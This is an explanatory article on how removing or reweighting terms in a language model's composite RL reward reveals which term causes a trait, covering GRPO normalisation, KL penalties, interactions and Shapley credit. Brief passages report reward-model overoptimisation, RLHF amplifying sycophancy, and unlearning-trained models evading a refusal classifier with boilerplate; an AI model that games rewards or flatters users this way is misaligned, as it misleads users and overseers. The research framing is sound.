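# Removing and reweighting reward terms to find out which one causes a language model's behaviour

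## What a composite reward is and how its terms are tested

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its own behaviour. A rule or a second model assigns each action a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to continue text and follow instructions. At that stage the actions are the model's answers to prompts.

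Developers rarely rely on one score, because they want answers that are correct, follow a fixed layout, stay in the user's language and finish before a length limit. The training code scores each of these separately and combines the scores into a composite reward. Each score is a reward term, and the number that multiplies it before the scores are combined is its weight.

Models often come out of this training with regular habits, such as writing at great length, mixing languages while reasoning, or flattering the user. A trait is a measurable habit of this kind. To find out which reward term produced a trait, researchers train the model again with one term removed or rescaled and compare the results. This procedure is called ablation. How much the comparison proves depends on how a reward term affects the finished model, and that effect is fairly indirect.

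### From a prompt to an update

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. In each training step, the policy answers a prompt, such as a maths problem, several times. The answers, called rollouts, differ because the policy samples its words at random. Scoring code computes a reward for each rollout, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout scored than the rollouts it is compared with. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Larger advantages, positive or negative, cause larger changes. The next step starts from the updated model.

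Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes the direction of the update as an average over rollouts of the advantage A times the gradient of the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word):

g = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response and π the policy. Algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate A. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice for training on human preferences, trains a second network alongside the policy. That network predicts, at every token, the reward still to come, and the advantage measures what happened against the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the second network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other:

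Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This step is called group normalisation. Every token in rollout i receives the same Aᵢ. Both algorithms also clip the update, so they stop pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours.

The reward terms are combined before the update, which matters for attribution. GRPO uses one number per rollout, so if a long, correct response switches to Russian halfway through, the update reinforces or discourages its length, correctness and use of Russian equally.

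### What each kind of term computes

In the simplest case a composite reward is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Real rewards are usually a bit messier. Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, is a convenient example because its technical report, *Magistral* (2025), gives the full reward formula, with numerical values.

The grader first checks that the response begins with a tag that opens the model's reasoning, contains exactly one pair of reasoning tags, and puts the final answer in a box (for mathematics) or a marked code block (for programming). A response that breaks any of these rules gets 0, and grading stops. A response that passes gets 0.1, and the correctness term adds 0.9 if a rule-based checker matches the answer to the reference or if the code passes all of 20 randomly chosen tests. For language consistency, the grader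 removes formulas and program text and runs a small classifier over the problem, the reasoning and the answer. If all three are classified as the same language, the reward rises by 0.1.

The length penalty is zero for most responses. It begins a fixed distance before the maximum length, grows linearly to −0.1 at the maximum, and stays there. It is meant to warn the model that the cutoff is near, not to encourage short answers. Mistral moved its starting point from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000 during training so that responses could keep growing. Other projects may use the name "length penalty" for a term with the opposite purpose.

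Taken literally, the rules amount to

R = F × (0.1 + 0.9C + 0.1L − P)

where F, C and L are 1 or 0 for format, correctness and language, and P lies between 0 and 0.1. Because F multiplies everything else, correctness is a gated term: it pays only if another condition holds. Four invented rollouts for one prompt, all short enough to escape the length penalty, show what happens to these numbers under plain GRPO.

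| Rollout | Format | Answer | Language | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | valid | correct | consistent | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| B | valid | correct | mixed | 1.0 | +0.88 |
| C | valid | wrong | consistent | 0.2 | −0.78 |
| D | closing tag missing | correct | consistent | 0 | −1.19 |

Rollout B mixes languages, and the update still makes it more likely. The language term only makes the push on B smaller than the push on A. Without that term A and B would both stand at about +1.00, and the numbers for C and D would shift as well, since all four share a mean and a standard deviation. (Mistral itself subtracted the group mean but took the standard deviation over a larger batch.)

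Terms like Magistral's are common. Lambert lists format rewards in DeepSeek-R1, Skywork OR-1 and others, language-consistency rewards in DeepSeek-R1, and length penalties in Kimi 1.5 and INTELLECT-2. Two other kinds of term require more than a simple program.

A learned reward model scores qualities, such as helpfulness, for which no checker exists. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a model r so that the probability of preferring response a to response b equals σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the weakness of this approach with an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers split the preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised policies against one and checked them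 with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, as the model used for training scored the policies too highly. The score a policy trains on is called a proxy score, and a more trusted score used only for checking is called a gold score.

A rubric item is one written criterion, such as "warns about the interaction between the two drugs", with its own weight. A judge model scores how fully a response meets it. A rubric of ten items therefore adds ten small terms to the composite reward.

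### The KL penalty

All the terms so far score a property of the text. The KL penalty scores distance from a starting point. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective, which the training tries to make as large as possible:

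J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the penalty is β times log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), so it is large when the response has become much more likely than it was under the starting model. The same text can have no penalty at the first training step and a substantial one at the thousandth. The formula doesn't refer to any particular trait, so the penalty discourages departures from whatever the starting model already did, good or bad.

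PPO-style training and GRPO also apply the KL penalty at different points in the code. In PPO-style training on human preferences, developers subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, so it becomes part of the advantage. GRPO computes the advantage from the reward alone and adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, so neither group normalisation nor clipping affects it. Removing the KL penalty is therefore a slightly different operation in the two algorithms, and changing its weight β under GRPO leaves the reward unchanged.

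According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty altogether. Mistral dropped it for Magistral, reasoning that the policy moves far from the reference model anyway and that keeping a copy of that model in memory uses too many resources. In Mistral's trials, the penalty mainly hindered training, according to *Magistral*.

### Three ways to intervene

The most common experiment is a leave-one-out run, which removes one term, keeps the others, and is compared with a run that uses the full reward. It tests whether the term was necessary for the trait. *STVG-R1* (2026), on a model that locates objects in videos, reports that training curves were nearly identical without the format reward, and explains that the starting model could already produce the required tags. A leave-one-out run can also show no change because another term encourages the same trait. The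 result always depends on the remaining terms and the starting model.

Training on one term alone tests whether that term is sufficient to produce a trait. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) describes a model that plays patients with substance use disorder. Its reward has two terms for attention to different parts of the prompt and one for closeness to a target length. Training on the length term alone kept the model as close to the target as training on all three, and no variant did better, so the length term was sufficient in that setting. This does not show that the length term produced the trait in the full-reward run, where it competed with the other two terms.

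*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) tests a composite reward both by removing one term at a time and by training on one term alone. The reward is used to train a model that rewrites examples, which researchers then use to fine-tune a second model. It combines a check that the rewrite still solves the task, a term for resemblance to the text the second model would naturally produce, and a term for diversity. Training on the task check alone gave the highest pass rate on that check, 78.25% against 74.96% for the full reward, but it led to the worst second model, which scored 39.23 on general benchmarks against 43.17. Removing only the resemblance term lowered the benchmark score by 3.80 points, and removing only the diversity term lowered it by 2.24. These drops add up to 6.04, but removing both terms lowered the score by only 3.94. The gap is an interaction, the part of the joint effect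 of two terms that is not the sum of their separate effects. The table gives a single figure per variant, so some of the gap may be noise.

A weight sweep is a set of runs that differ only in the weight of one term, used to show how the trait responds. Removing the term sets its weight to zero, which is one end of the sweep. A researcher who tests only the two ends cannot tell whether the trait changes smoothly or jumps. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varies the strength of a length penalty that multiplies the reward instead of adding to it. At the strongest setting, training mostly shortened the responses. As the penalty weakened, responses grew gradually longer. Task performance improved at first, then levelled off while the responses kept getting longer.

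### Benchmark accuracy and traits

That last result affects how to read most published ablations, because they measure accuracy. This is reasonable for an engineer deciding whether to keep a term. *TPRU* (2026), on models that reason about sequences of images, is typical. Removing the format reward lowered the scores marginally, and the paper concludes that the term was not the main source of the model's reasoning ability. This finding about ability doesn't show whether the model writes differently without the term.

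To find out which reward term causes a trait, researchers have to measure the trait itself, because task accuracy may not reflect it. *ATLAS* (2026), on visual reasoning, removes three reward terms one at a time and reports accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception. Accuracy was 51.3 with the full reward, 50.0 without the format term, and 47.0 without a penalty for overusing certain special tokens. Removing the length penalty did not improve accuracy, but it made the average output 43.8% longer. The accuracy results alone would not reveal this increase, which was the largest change in how the model writes.

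Changing a reward term can also affect a trait that the term doesn't name. Mistral tried replacing Magistral's all-or-nothing correctness reward for code with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed. After 250 steps on a 24-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a coding benchmark was 2% lower, and response length had grown more slowly. Mistral also made small changes to a trained model's parameters and found that the reward, excluding the length penalty, rose with the logarithm of output length. Longer reasoning produced more correct answers in that training, which seems a likelier source of Magistral's long responses than the length term. Mistral's reported ablations never removed the format, length or language term, so the evidence on each is indirect, including the remark that early runs without language constraints often mixed languages.

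A trait should be measured separately from the reward used in training, because the reward's own measure can miss it. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) deals with unlearning, which means training a model to stop revealing what it knows about a chosen subject. It compares four complete rewards, not the terms of one, but the same method can be used to test individual terms. It scores helpfulness, leakage of the forbidden knowledge, refusal and unwanted changes of language as separate outcomes, on prompts that were not used in training. One of the four rewards used a classifier to discourage refusals. Some models trained on it answered with general boilerplate about AI policy, which the classifier counted as non-refusal but a separate audit marked as refusal or avoidance.

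## What theory predicts when reward terms are combined

Training a model with and without a reward term takes a lot of compute, but a formula predicts the outcome in an idealised case. If the objective includes a KL penalty and training finds the best possible policy, the formula gives the probability of every response, and therefore the rate of every trait, for any set of reward weights. Real training only approaches this ideal, but the formula still shows how two correct ablations of the same reward can give the same term very different amounts of credit.

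### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a prompt x, let R(x, y) be the composite reward of response y. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref. The policy that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. In other words, the best policy is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small β makes these factors extreme, and a large β keeps them close to 1.

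Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) prove this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and interpret it as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The reference policy is the prior belief, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the revised belief. No reward can therefore bring out a response to which the reference policy gives a probability of exactly zero.

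The proof takes a few lines, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a version that also measures how far any other policy falls short. Solving the formula for R gives R = β(log π* − log π_ref + log Z). Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z(x) doesn't depend on π. The other term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. (The paper writes β for the inverse of the penalty's strength, as several others on this subject do. The equation here uses β for the strength itself.)

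When R is a weighted sum of terms, taking logarithms gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + (w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)) / β − log Z(x)

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for this case with any number of rewards. Each term adds its own amount to the log-probability of a response. The normalizer log Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared, and the log of their probability ratio is a sum of contributions.

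This additivity is dependable enough to have practical uses. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine the next-token predictions of models tuned for different objectives, in proportions the user chooses. With three equally weighted objectives, the overall reward was 12.8% higher than when they merged the models' parameters. A developer could use this method to lower a weight, or set it to zero, without retraining. The method is approximate because the formula holds for whole responses, while the models predict one token at a time.

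*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) estimates the optimal policy's behaviour without any training. It samples 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy, weights each in proportion to exp(R/β), and takes weighted averages over them. A researcher who scored such a sample separately on each reward term could estimate the effect of removing any combination of terms. The estimates would miss responses too rare to appear in the sample, and they would describe the optimal policy, which a trained model may not reach.

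The rate of a trait is the total probability of all responses that have it. This total depends on Z(x), which changes whenever any weight changes. So although the reward terms add in a response's log-probability, their effects on the trait's rate usually don't add.

### How one weight changes a trait

Let T(y) be 1 if response y has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. (For a trait such as length, T can be the number of tokens.) If a developer raises the weight wᵢ slightly, the log-probability of each response under π* changes at the rate (rᵢ(y) − E[rᵢ]) / β. Responses that score above the current average on term i become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Multiplying by T and averaging over responses gives the change in the trait:

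dE[T] / dwᵢ = Cov(T, rᵢ) / β

The covariance between the trait and the term is positive if responses with the trait score higher on the term, on average, than responses without it. It is computed under the policy that is optimal at the current weights, so it changes as training conditions change.

Under this rule, a reward term can change a trait it doesn't measure. Suppose 5% of the starting model's answers to some prompt are long, half of the long answers cite a source, and no short answer does. With β = 1, a term that gives a reward of 2 for citing a source raises the share of long answers from 5% to 18.1%. An ablation would correctly show that removing the citation term makes answers shorter.

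*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports a similar case from real training. One reward term scored whether an answer had the right basic elements, and another scored whether it combined elements in the right structure. Training on the structure term alone gave about the same element accuracy as training on the element term, presumably because answers with the right structure also tended to contain the right elements.

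For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap between the average scores of responses with and without the trait, where p is the trait's current rate. Even a large gap has little effect if the trait is almost absent or almost universal, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this to explain why a model that is confident of the facts should be hard to push into sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief.

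They also tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of the change. For each question in which a user hinted at a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then sampled N responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This selection method follows a slightly different formula from training with a KL penalty, so the test supports the predicted direction of the change but not its predicted size.

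The covariance rule predicts the effect of small changes in a reward term's weight, but a large change can have the opposite effect. Shapira and colleagues trace this to rare responses with very high scores. Suppose responses without a trait all score 1, while nine in ten responses with it score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The average score with the trait is only 0.5, so a weak push (β = 10) makes the trait rarer, lowering its odds (the probability of the trait divided by the probability of its absence) by about 4%. At β = 1, the exponential factor for the few responses scoring 5 dominates, and the odds rise almost sixfold. Experiments with the same reward at these two strengths would therefore find opposite effects.

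Differentiating once more, with respect to a second weight, gives the cross-effect of two terms:

∂²E[T] / ∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[(T − E[T])(rᵢ − E[rᵢ])(rⱼ − E[rⱼ])] / β²

The numerator, known as the third joint cumulant, measures whether raising the weight of term j strengthens or weakens the covariance between the trait and term i. If it is zero, the two terms don't interact for small changes in weight. When both terms reward the same yes-or-no trait, it is proportional to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the fraction of responses with the trait. This is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it, so the sign of an interaction can depend on how common the trait already is.

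### Two terms that pay for the same trait

Suppose the starting model shows the trait in 5% of its responses to a prompt. Two reward terms each add 2 to the reward when the trait is present, no other term depends on it, and β = 1. Each term then multiplies the odds of the trait by e², or about 7.39. The same calculation gives very different results from a starting rate of 50%.

| Terms in the reward | Trait rate, starting at 5% | Trait rate, starting at 50% |
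|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Either one alone | 28.0% | 88.1% |
| Both | 74.2% | 98.2% |

When the rate starts at 5%, adding either term alone raises it by 23.0 points, and adding both raises it by 69.2. Removing either term from the full reward lowers the rate by 46.2 points. The two single-term gains add up to 46.0 points, less than the total rise, and the two leave-one-out losses add up to 92.4, more than the total rise. The interaction is the total rise minus the sum of the single-term gains, or +23.2 points.

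From the 50% start, the interaction is −28.0 points. Each term alone raises the trait by 38.1 points and the two together raise it by 48.2, so removing either one lowers it by only 10.1. A researcher who ran only leave-one-out tests might conclude that neither term matters much. The two cases differ only in the starting model, with the same terms, weights and β.

### When log-odds add

Each term adds exactly 2 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), whether the starting rate is 5% or 50%. From 5%, the log-odds rise from −2.94 to −0.94 with one term and to +1.06 with both.

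The two terms' contributions to the log-odds add because both terms depend only on the trait. More generally, Shapira and colleagues' result for yes-or-no traits implies that the best policy multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's responses with the trait and m₀ is the average over those without it. The contributions add exactly if the scores on different terms are statistically independent among responses with the trait and also among those without it. If the scores are correlated within either group, the contributions generally don't add.

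In the citation example, the effects of two reward terms on the log-odds of a long answer don't simply add. If each term adds 2 to the reward for citing a source, either one alone raises the log-odds by 1.43, but both together raise them by 3.33, because both terms favour the same half of the long answers. The share of long answers rises from 5% to 18.1% with one term and to 59.4% with both.

The effects of reward terms on a trait's log-odds can add up on each prompt but not after averaging over prompts. Suppose half the prompts never elicit the trait and the other half elicit it 10% of the time, so the overall rate is 5%. Adding one term that gives a reward of 2 for the trait raises the overall rate to 22.5%, and adding a second identical term raises it to 42.9%. The first term increases the overall log-odds by 1.71 and the second by only 0.95, although each adds exactly 2 on every prompt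 where the trait can occur. Log-odds are therefore a better scale than percentages for comparing ablations, but only when each prompt is compared separately.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest correction that cancels a trait's growth is to subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response with the trait. Holding long answers at 5% takes a penalty of 1.43 with one citation term and 3.33 with two, so a penalty that worked in one composite reward may be too weak or too strong in another.

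### Multiplied and gated terms

Many composite rewards multiply terms together or contain gated terms. The formula for π* still applies if R is the whole reward, but R is no longer a sum of separate contributions. Suppose C is 1 for a correct answer, S is 1 for a short one, both are 0 otherwise, and the reward is w₁C + w₂CS. The product CS is 1 only if the answer is both correct and short, so the effect of w₂ depends on how often the model is correct, which w₁ changes.

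Suppose the starting model answers correctly 10% of the time, and half of both its correct and incorrect answers are short. With β = 1, a plain bonus of 2 for short answers raises their share from 50% to 88.1%, regardless of the size of the correctness term. If the bonus is gated so that it applies only to correct answers, it raises the share to 62.1%. A correctness term of 4 has no effect on the share of short answers by itself, but adding it to the gated bonus raises the share to 86.6%, because most answers are now correct and can receive the bonus. This 24.5-point interaction between the two terms comes entirely from the gate.

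Removing a term is also ambiguous when reward terms are multiplied. In the Magistral formula, the format check multiplies everything else. Fixing it at 1 would reward badly formatted answers as if they were well formatted, and fixing it at 0 would make the entire reward 0. Similarly, a researcher who removes correctness from a gated reward can drop the reward for correctness and keep the gate, or drop both, and the two runs test different things. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, lets "pitfall" rubric items cancel both the reward for the final answer and the credit from the other rubric items. The weights of those other items matter only among responses that avoid the pitfall.

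A rule that requires every check to pass is also a product of 0-or-1 scores. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) study judge models that grade responses with lists of yes-or-no checks. They calculate that if ten independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct responses, only about 60% of correct responses will pass all ten. In one experiment, they kept a judge's answers to each check fixed but changed the combining rule to allow one failed check, which raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. An ablation of the checks alone would have missed the combining rule, which had the largest influence on the score.

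Researchers have compared gated rewards, where one term depends on another, with summed rewards in real training. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports that replacing a conciseness term that depends on correctness with a plain weighted sum lowered the correctness reward by 9.8%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports worse training without a gate. Both results concern performance, not other traits.

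### Dividing the credit between terms

The four rates from the 5% start are enough to compare three rules for sharing credit. The leave-one-out rule credits each term with the drop in the rate when it is removed from the full reward. The single-term rule credits it with the rise in the rate when it is the only term. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a term's contribution over every order in which the terms could be added. With two terms, each contributes 23.0 points when added first and 46.2 when added second, so its Shapley value is 34.6 points.

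| Rule | Credit per term, 5% start | Sum | Credit per term, 50% start | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 46.2 | 92.4 | 10.1 | 20.2 |
| Single-term | 23.0 | 46.0 | 38.1 | 76.2 |
| Shapley value | 34.6 | 69.2 | 24.1 | 48.2 |
| Actual rise | | 69.2 | | 48.2 |

For n terms the Shapley value of term i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of the other terms, and v(S) is the rate of the trait after training on the terms in S. As Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, explain, it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions. The credits add up to the total, terms that contribute equally receive equal credit, a term that never changes anything receives none, and credits add when two games are added together.

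These conditions don't determine which rule to use. Leave-one-out assumes the rest of the reward stays fixed, which suits a developer deciding whether to drop a term. It assigns all 23.2 points of the interaction to each of the two terms, so it counts the interaction twice. The single-term rule takes the starting model as the right point of comparison and ignores the interaction. The Shapley value treats every order of adding terms as equally relevant, so it splits the interaction evenly. This split is a convention, and no experiment that adds or removes one term in this example would change the rate by 34.6 points.

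The Shapley value also depends on the scale used to measure how often the trait appears. If one term gives a reward of 1 for the trait, the other gives 3, and the trait starts at 5%, the smaller term receives 25% of the credit in log-odds but 22% in percentage points.

The number of training runs is a more serious obstacle. A full factorial design tests every combination of terms, which for n terms means 2ⁿ conditions, including the starting model with no terms. A reward with four terms has 16 conditions, and a rubric with ten items has 1,024, before anyone repeats a run to measure random variation. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), on systems of several cooperating agents, describes the usual shortcut, which is to sample random orders, add the agents one at a time in each, and average each agent's contributions. This gives an unbiased estimate. With ten reward terms, each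 sampled order still needs up to nine new training runs. Testing only single terms and pairs takes 55 runs plus the starting model, but assumes that interactions among three or more terms are negligible.

Researchers who apply Shapley values to reinforcement learning have assigned credit to things other than whole reward terms, perhaps because crediting reward terms takes more compute. Cao and colleagues divide a reward among the tokens, phrases or sentences of one response. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, divide it among several suggestions within one response, such as travel destinations. *SAVOIR* (2026) credits utterances in a conversation, and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) credits features of the situation in which a system acts. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) credits agents in a team, and approximates the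 Shapley value with a leave-one-out difference, masking one agent at a time. All of these divide a reward or outcome among parts of the system's behaviour or its inputs, whereas ablation is meant to divide a change in behaviour among the parts of a reward.

Asgari and colleagues come closer because they assign credit to individual checks in a rubric. If a response fails three checks, the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit for rejecting it. Leave-one-out gives each check nothing, because the other two would still reject the response. The calculation is exact and takes little compute because it uses a judge's verdicts on existing responses. It shows which checks determined the score, but it can't show how a model trained on that score would behave.

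The runs in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* amount to a small factorial design for its resemblance and diversity terms. Applying the Shapley formula to their benchmark scores credits the resemblance term with 2.75 points and the diversity term with 1.19, each about 1.05 points less than the term's leave-one-out loss. *SAVOIR* tested two parts of its reward calculation separately, together and with neither. They improved a dialogue score by 3.1% and 4.2% separately and by 7.5% together, so there was almost no interaction. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, removing two features of the conciseness reward lowered performance by 3.9% and 4.9% separately and by 8.3% together, which is also close to additive. All three designs measure task performance, and the papers report too little about random variation to distinguish a small interaction from noise.

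In *MCP Bridge* (2025), a paper on models that call external tools, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 67.1 on tool use after training on a format reward alone, and 67.4 when the reward also covered choosing the right tool. But each score is the best result across several training algorithms, and the two come from different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm.

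A better template for such tests comes from outside language modelling. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) trains several kinds of neural network with and without a reward bonus for exploration, repeating each combination. It then applies analysis of variance, a standard test of whether the effect of one factor depends on another. Because success rates can't exceed 100% and their spread differed greatly between combinations, it also compares each interaction with the results of 20,000 random reshufflings of the bonus labels. An ablation of a composite reward could use the same procedure with two reward terms as the factors.

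At the optimum, the reward of a response minus its KL penalty equals β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt, so the penalty is largest on the responses with the highest reward. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) studies why summaries lose emotional tone during training on human preferences, and assigns about 82% of the negative attribution on emotional words to the KL penalty. This is weak evidence that the penalty caused the change, because a policy near its optimum would show a large penalty on anything the reward had made more common. Comparing runs with different values of β is a more direct test.

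### Rewards without a KL penalty

Korbak and colleagues show that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the response with the highest reward, or divides it among the top responses if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response.

Changing a weight then has no effect on the best policy until a different response takes the lead. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. Response a scores 1 on the first term and 0 on the second, while response b scores 0.4 and 0.5. With the first weight fixed at 1, a earns 1 and b earns 0.4 + 0.5w₂. The best policy always gives a as long as w₂ is below 1.2, and always gives b above it. If the KL penalty is present and the starting model gives a and b equally often, the change is gradual, as the share of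 responses that are b shows:

| w₂ | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | tie |
| 1.4 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 100.0% | 100% |

Without the penalty, removing the second term in a leave-one-out run changes nothing if w₂ was 1.1 and completely reverses the behaviour if it was 1.3. A run that shows no change therefore doesn't prove that the term is irrelevant, since the same run might have shown a reversal if the weight had been slightly larger.

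Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy can exclude a balanced response whatever weights the developer chooses. For example, a third response that scores 0.6 and 0.2 would lose to a or b at every value of w₂, even though it beats a on one term and b on the other. With a KL penalty, it would still appear some of the time.

A weight sweep over many prompts may look smooth even if the behaviour on each prompt changes abruptly. Each prompt has its own candidate responses and its own threshold, so the average trait rate rises in many small steps. Plotting results for individual prompts would show whether the change was gradual within each one.

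### How real training differs from the optimum

Developers usually stop training before the policy collapses. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference model works as an implicit KL penalty, and that PPO also limits each update. A run without an explicit KL penalty is therefore likely to finish between the two cases in the table. According to the paper, though, Korbak and colleagues' exact result probably doesn't carry over to these implicit limits.

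Some training code also changes β during the run. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust it to keep the KL divergence close to a target. This can completely hide the effect of an ablation. In the example with two terms and a 5% start, the optimal policy has the trait 74.2% of the time and a KL divergence of 1.66 from the reference policy. If a researcher removes one term and the code keeps the divergence at 1.66, β falls from 1 to 0.5. The remaining term then has twice the weight relative to β, and the trait rate returns to 74.2%. The leave-one-out run would show no effect from a term that accounts for 46.2 percentage points at a fixed β.

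The objective is also quite flat near the optimum. In the same example, its best possible value is 1.303, and a policy that has the trait 64.2% of the time instead of the optimal 74.2% reaches 1.279, less than 2% lower. A training curve can therefore appear to have converged while the trait is still ten percentage points from its predicted rate, so a difference of that size between two ablation runs may only mean that one of them stopped earlier.

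Rare traits are a further difficulty, because training can reinforce only what the policy samples. With eight rollouts per prompt and a trait that appears 5% of the time, about two thirds of the groups contain no example of the trait, so terms that reward it give no signal in those groups. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit learned on one kind of question may spread to others.

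Korbak and colleagues distinguish between training that goes wrong because the reward defines the wrong target and training that goes wrong because the algorithm fails to reach the right one. They also mention a result from researchers at Anthropic that the theory of the target doesn't explain: the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. Removing a reward term changes both the target and the path that training takes towards it, so a single leave-one-out run cannot show which change altered the trait.

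## How the training algorithm changes the weights that designers set

The formula for the best policy uses the weights exactly as the designer set them, but most training code rescales the rewards before each update by an amount that depends on which terms are present. Removing one term can therefore change how strongly all the others affect the updates.

### Removing a term under GRPO

Suppose a prompt has four rollouts. Their correctness scores are (1, 1, 0, 0), their format scores are (1, 0, 1, 0), and both terms have a weight of 1. The totals are (2, 1, 1, 0), with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). Being correct adds 0.71 to a rollout's advantage and being wrong subtracts 0.71. The size of this change, 0.71, is the correctness term's push.

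Without the format term, the totals are (1, 1, 0, 0), the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are (1, 1, −1, −1). The push from correctness rises by 41%, to 1, although its weight is the same. If correct answers in this training tend to be long, the run without the format term may produce longer answers. A researcher would then conclude that the format term had been keeping answers short.

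The size of this side effect depends on how the terms vary together. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that the variance of the total reward is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of terms, counting each term's own variance. Terms that rise and fall together make the standard deviation larger, and terms that oppose each other make it smaller. Keeping correctness at (1, 1, 0, 0) and changing only the format scores gives:

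| Format scores | Standard deviation of totals | Push from correctness, both terms | Push without format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0), same as correctness | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +100% |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), unrelated | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | +41% |
| (0, 0, 0, 1), mostly opposed | 0.43 | 1.15 | 1.00 | −13% |

In the first row, the larger contribution from correctness exactly replaces the lost contribution from format, so all four advantages stay the same and an ablation would show no effect.

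The effect can be much larger than 41%. Hu and colleagues give an example with three terms, one of which accounts for 91% of the total variance. From their figures, removing that term would multiply the push from the other two by about 4.7.

Within one prompt, all the remaining terms grow or shrink by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. The factor differs between prompts, so their balance across a whole batch can shift. The balance between the reward and the KL penalty also shifts, because GRPO adds the penalty after normalisation. Dividing the rewards by σ has the same effect on the direction of the update as multiplying β by σ. In the four-rollout example, removing the format term lowers σ from 0.71 to 0.5, which makes the KL penalty 29% weaker relative to the reward.

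### Weights that cancel out

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number has no effect under GRPO. With both weights at 10, the totals in the example are (20, 10, 10, 0). The mean and standard deviation are also ten times larger, so the advantages don't change. But in the theory of the best policy, multiplying all the weights by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten.
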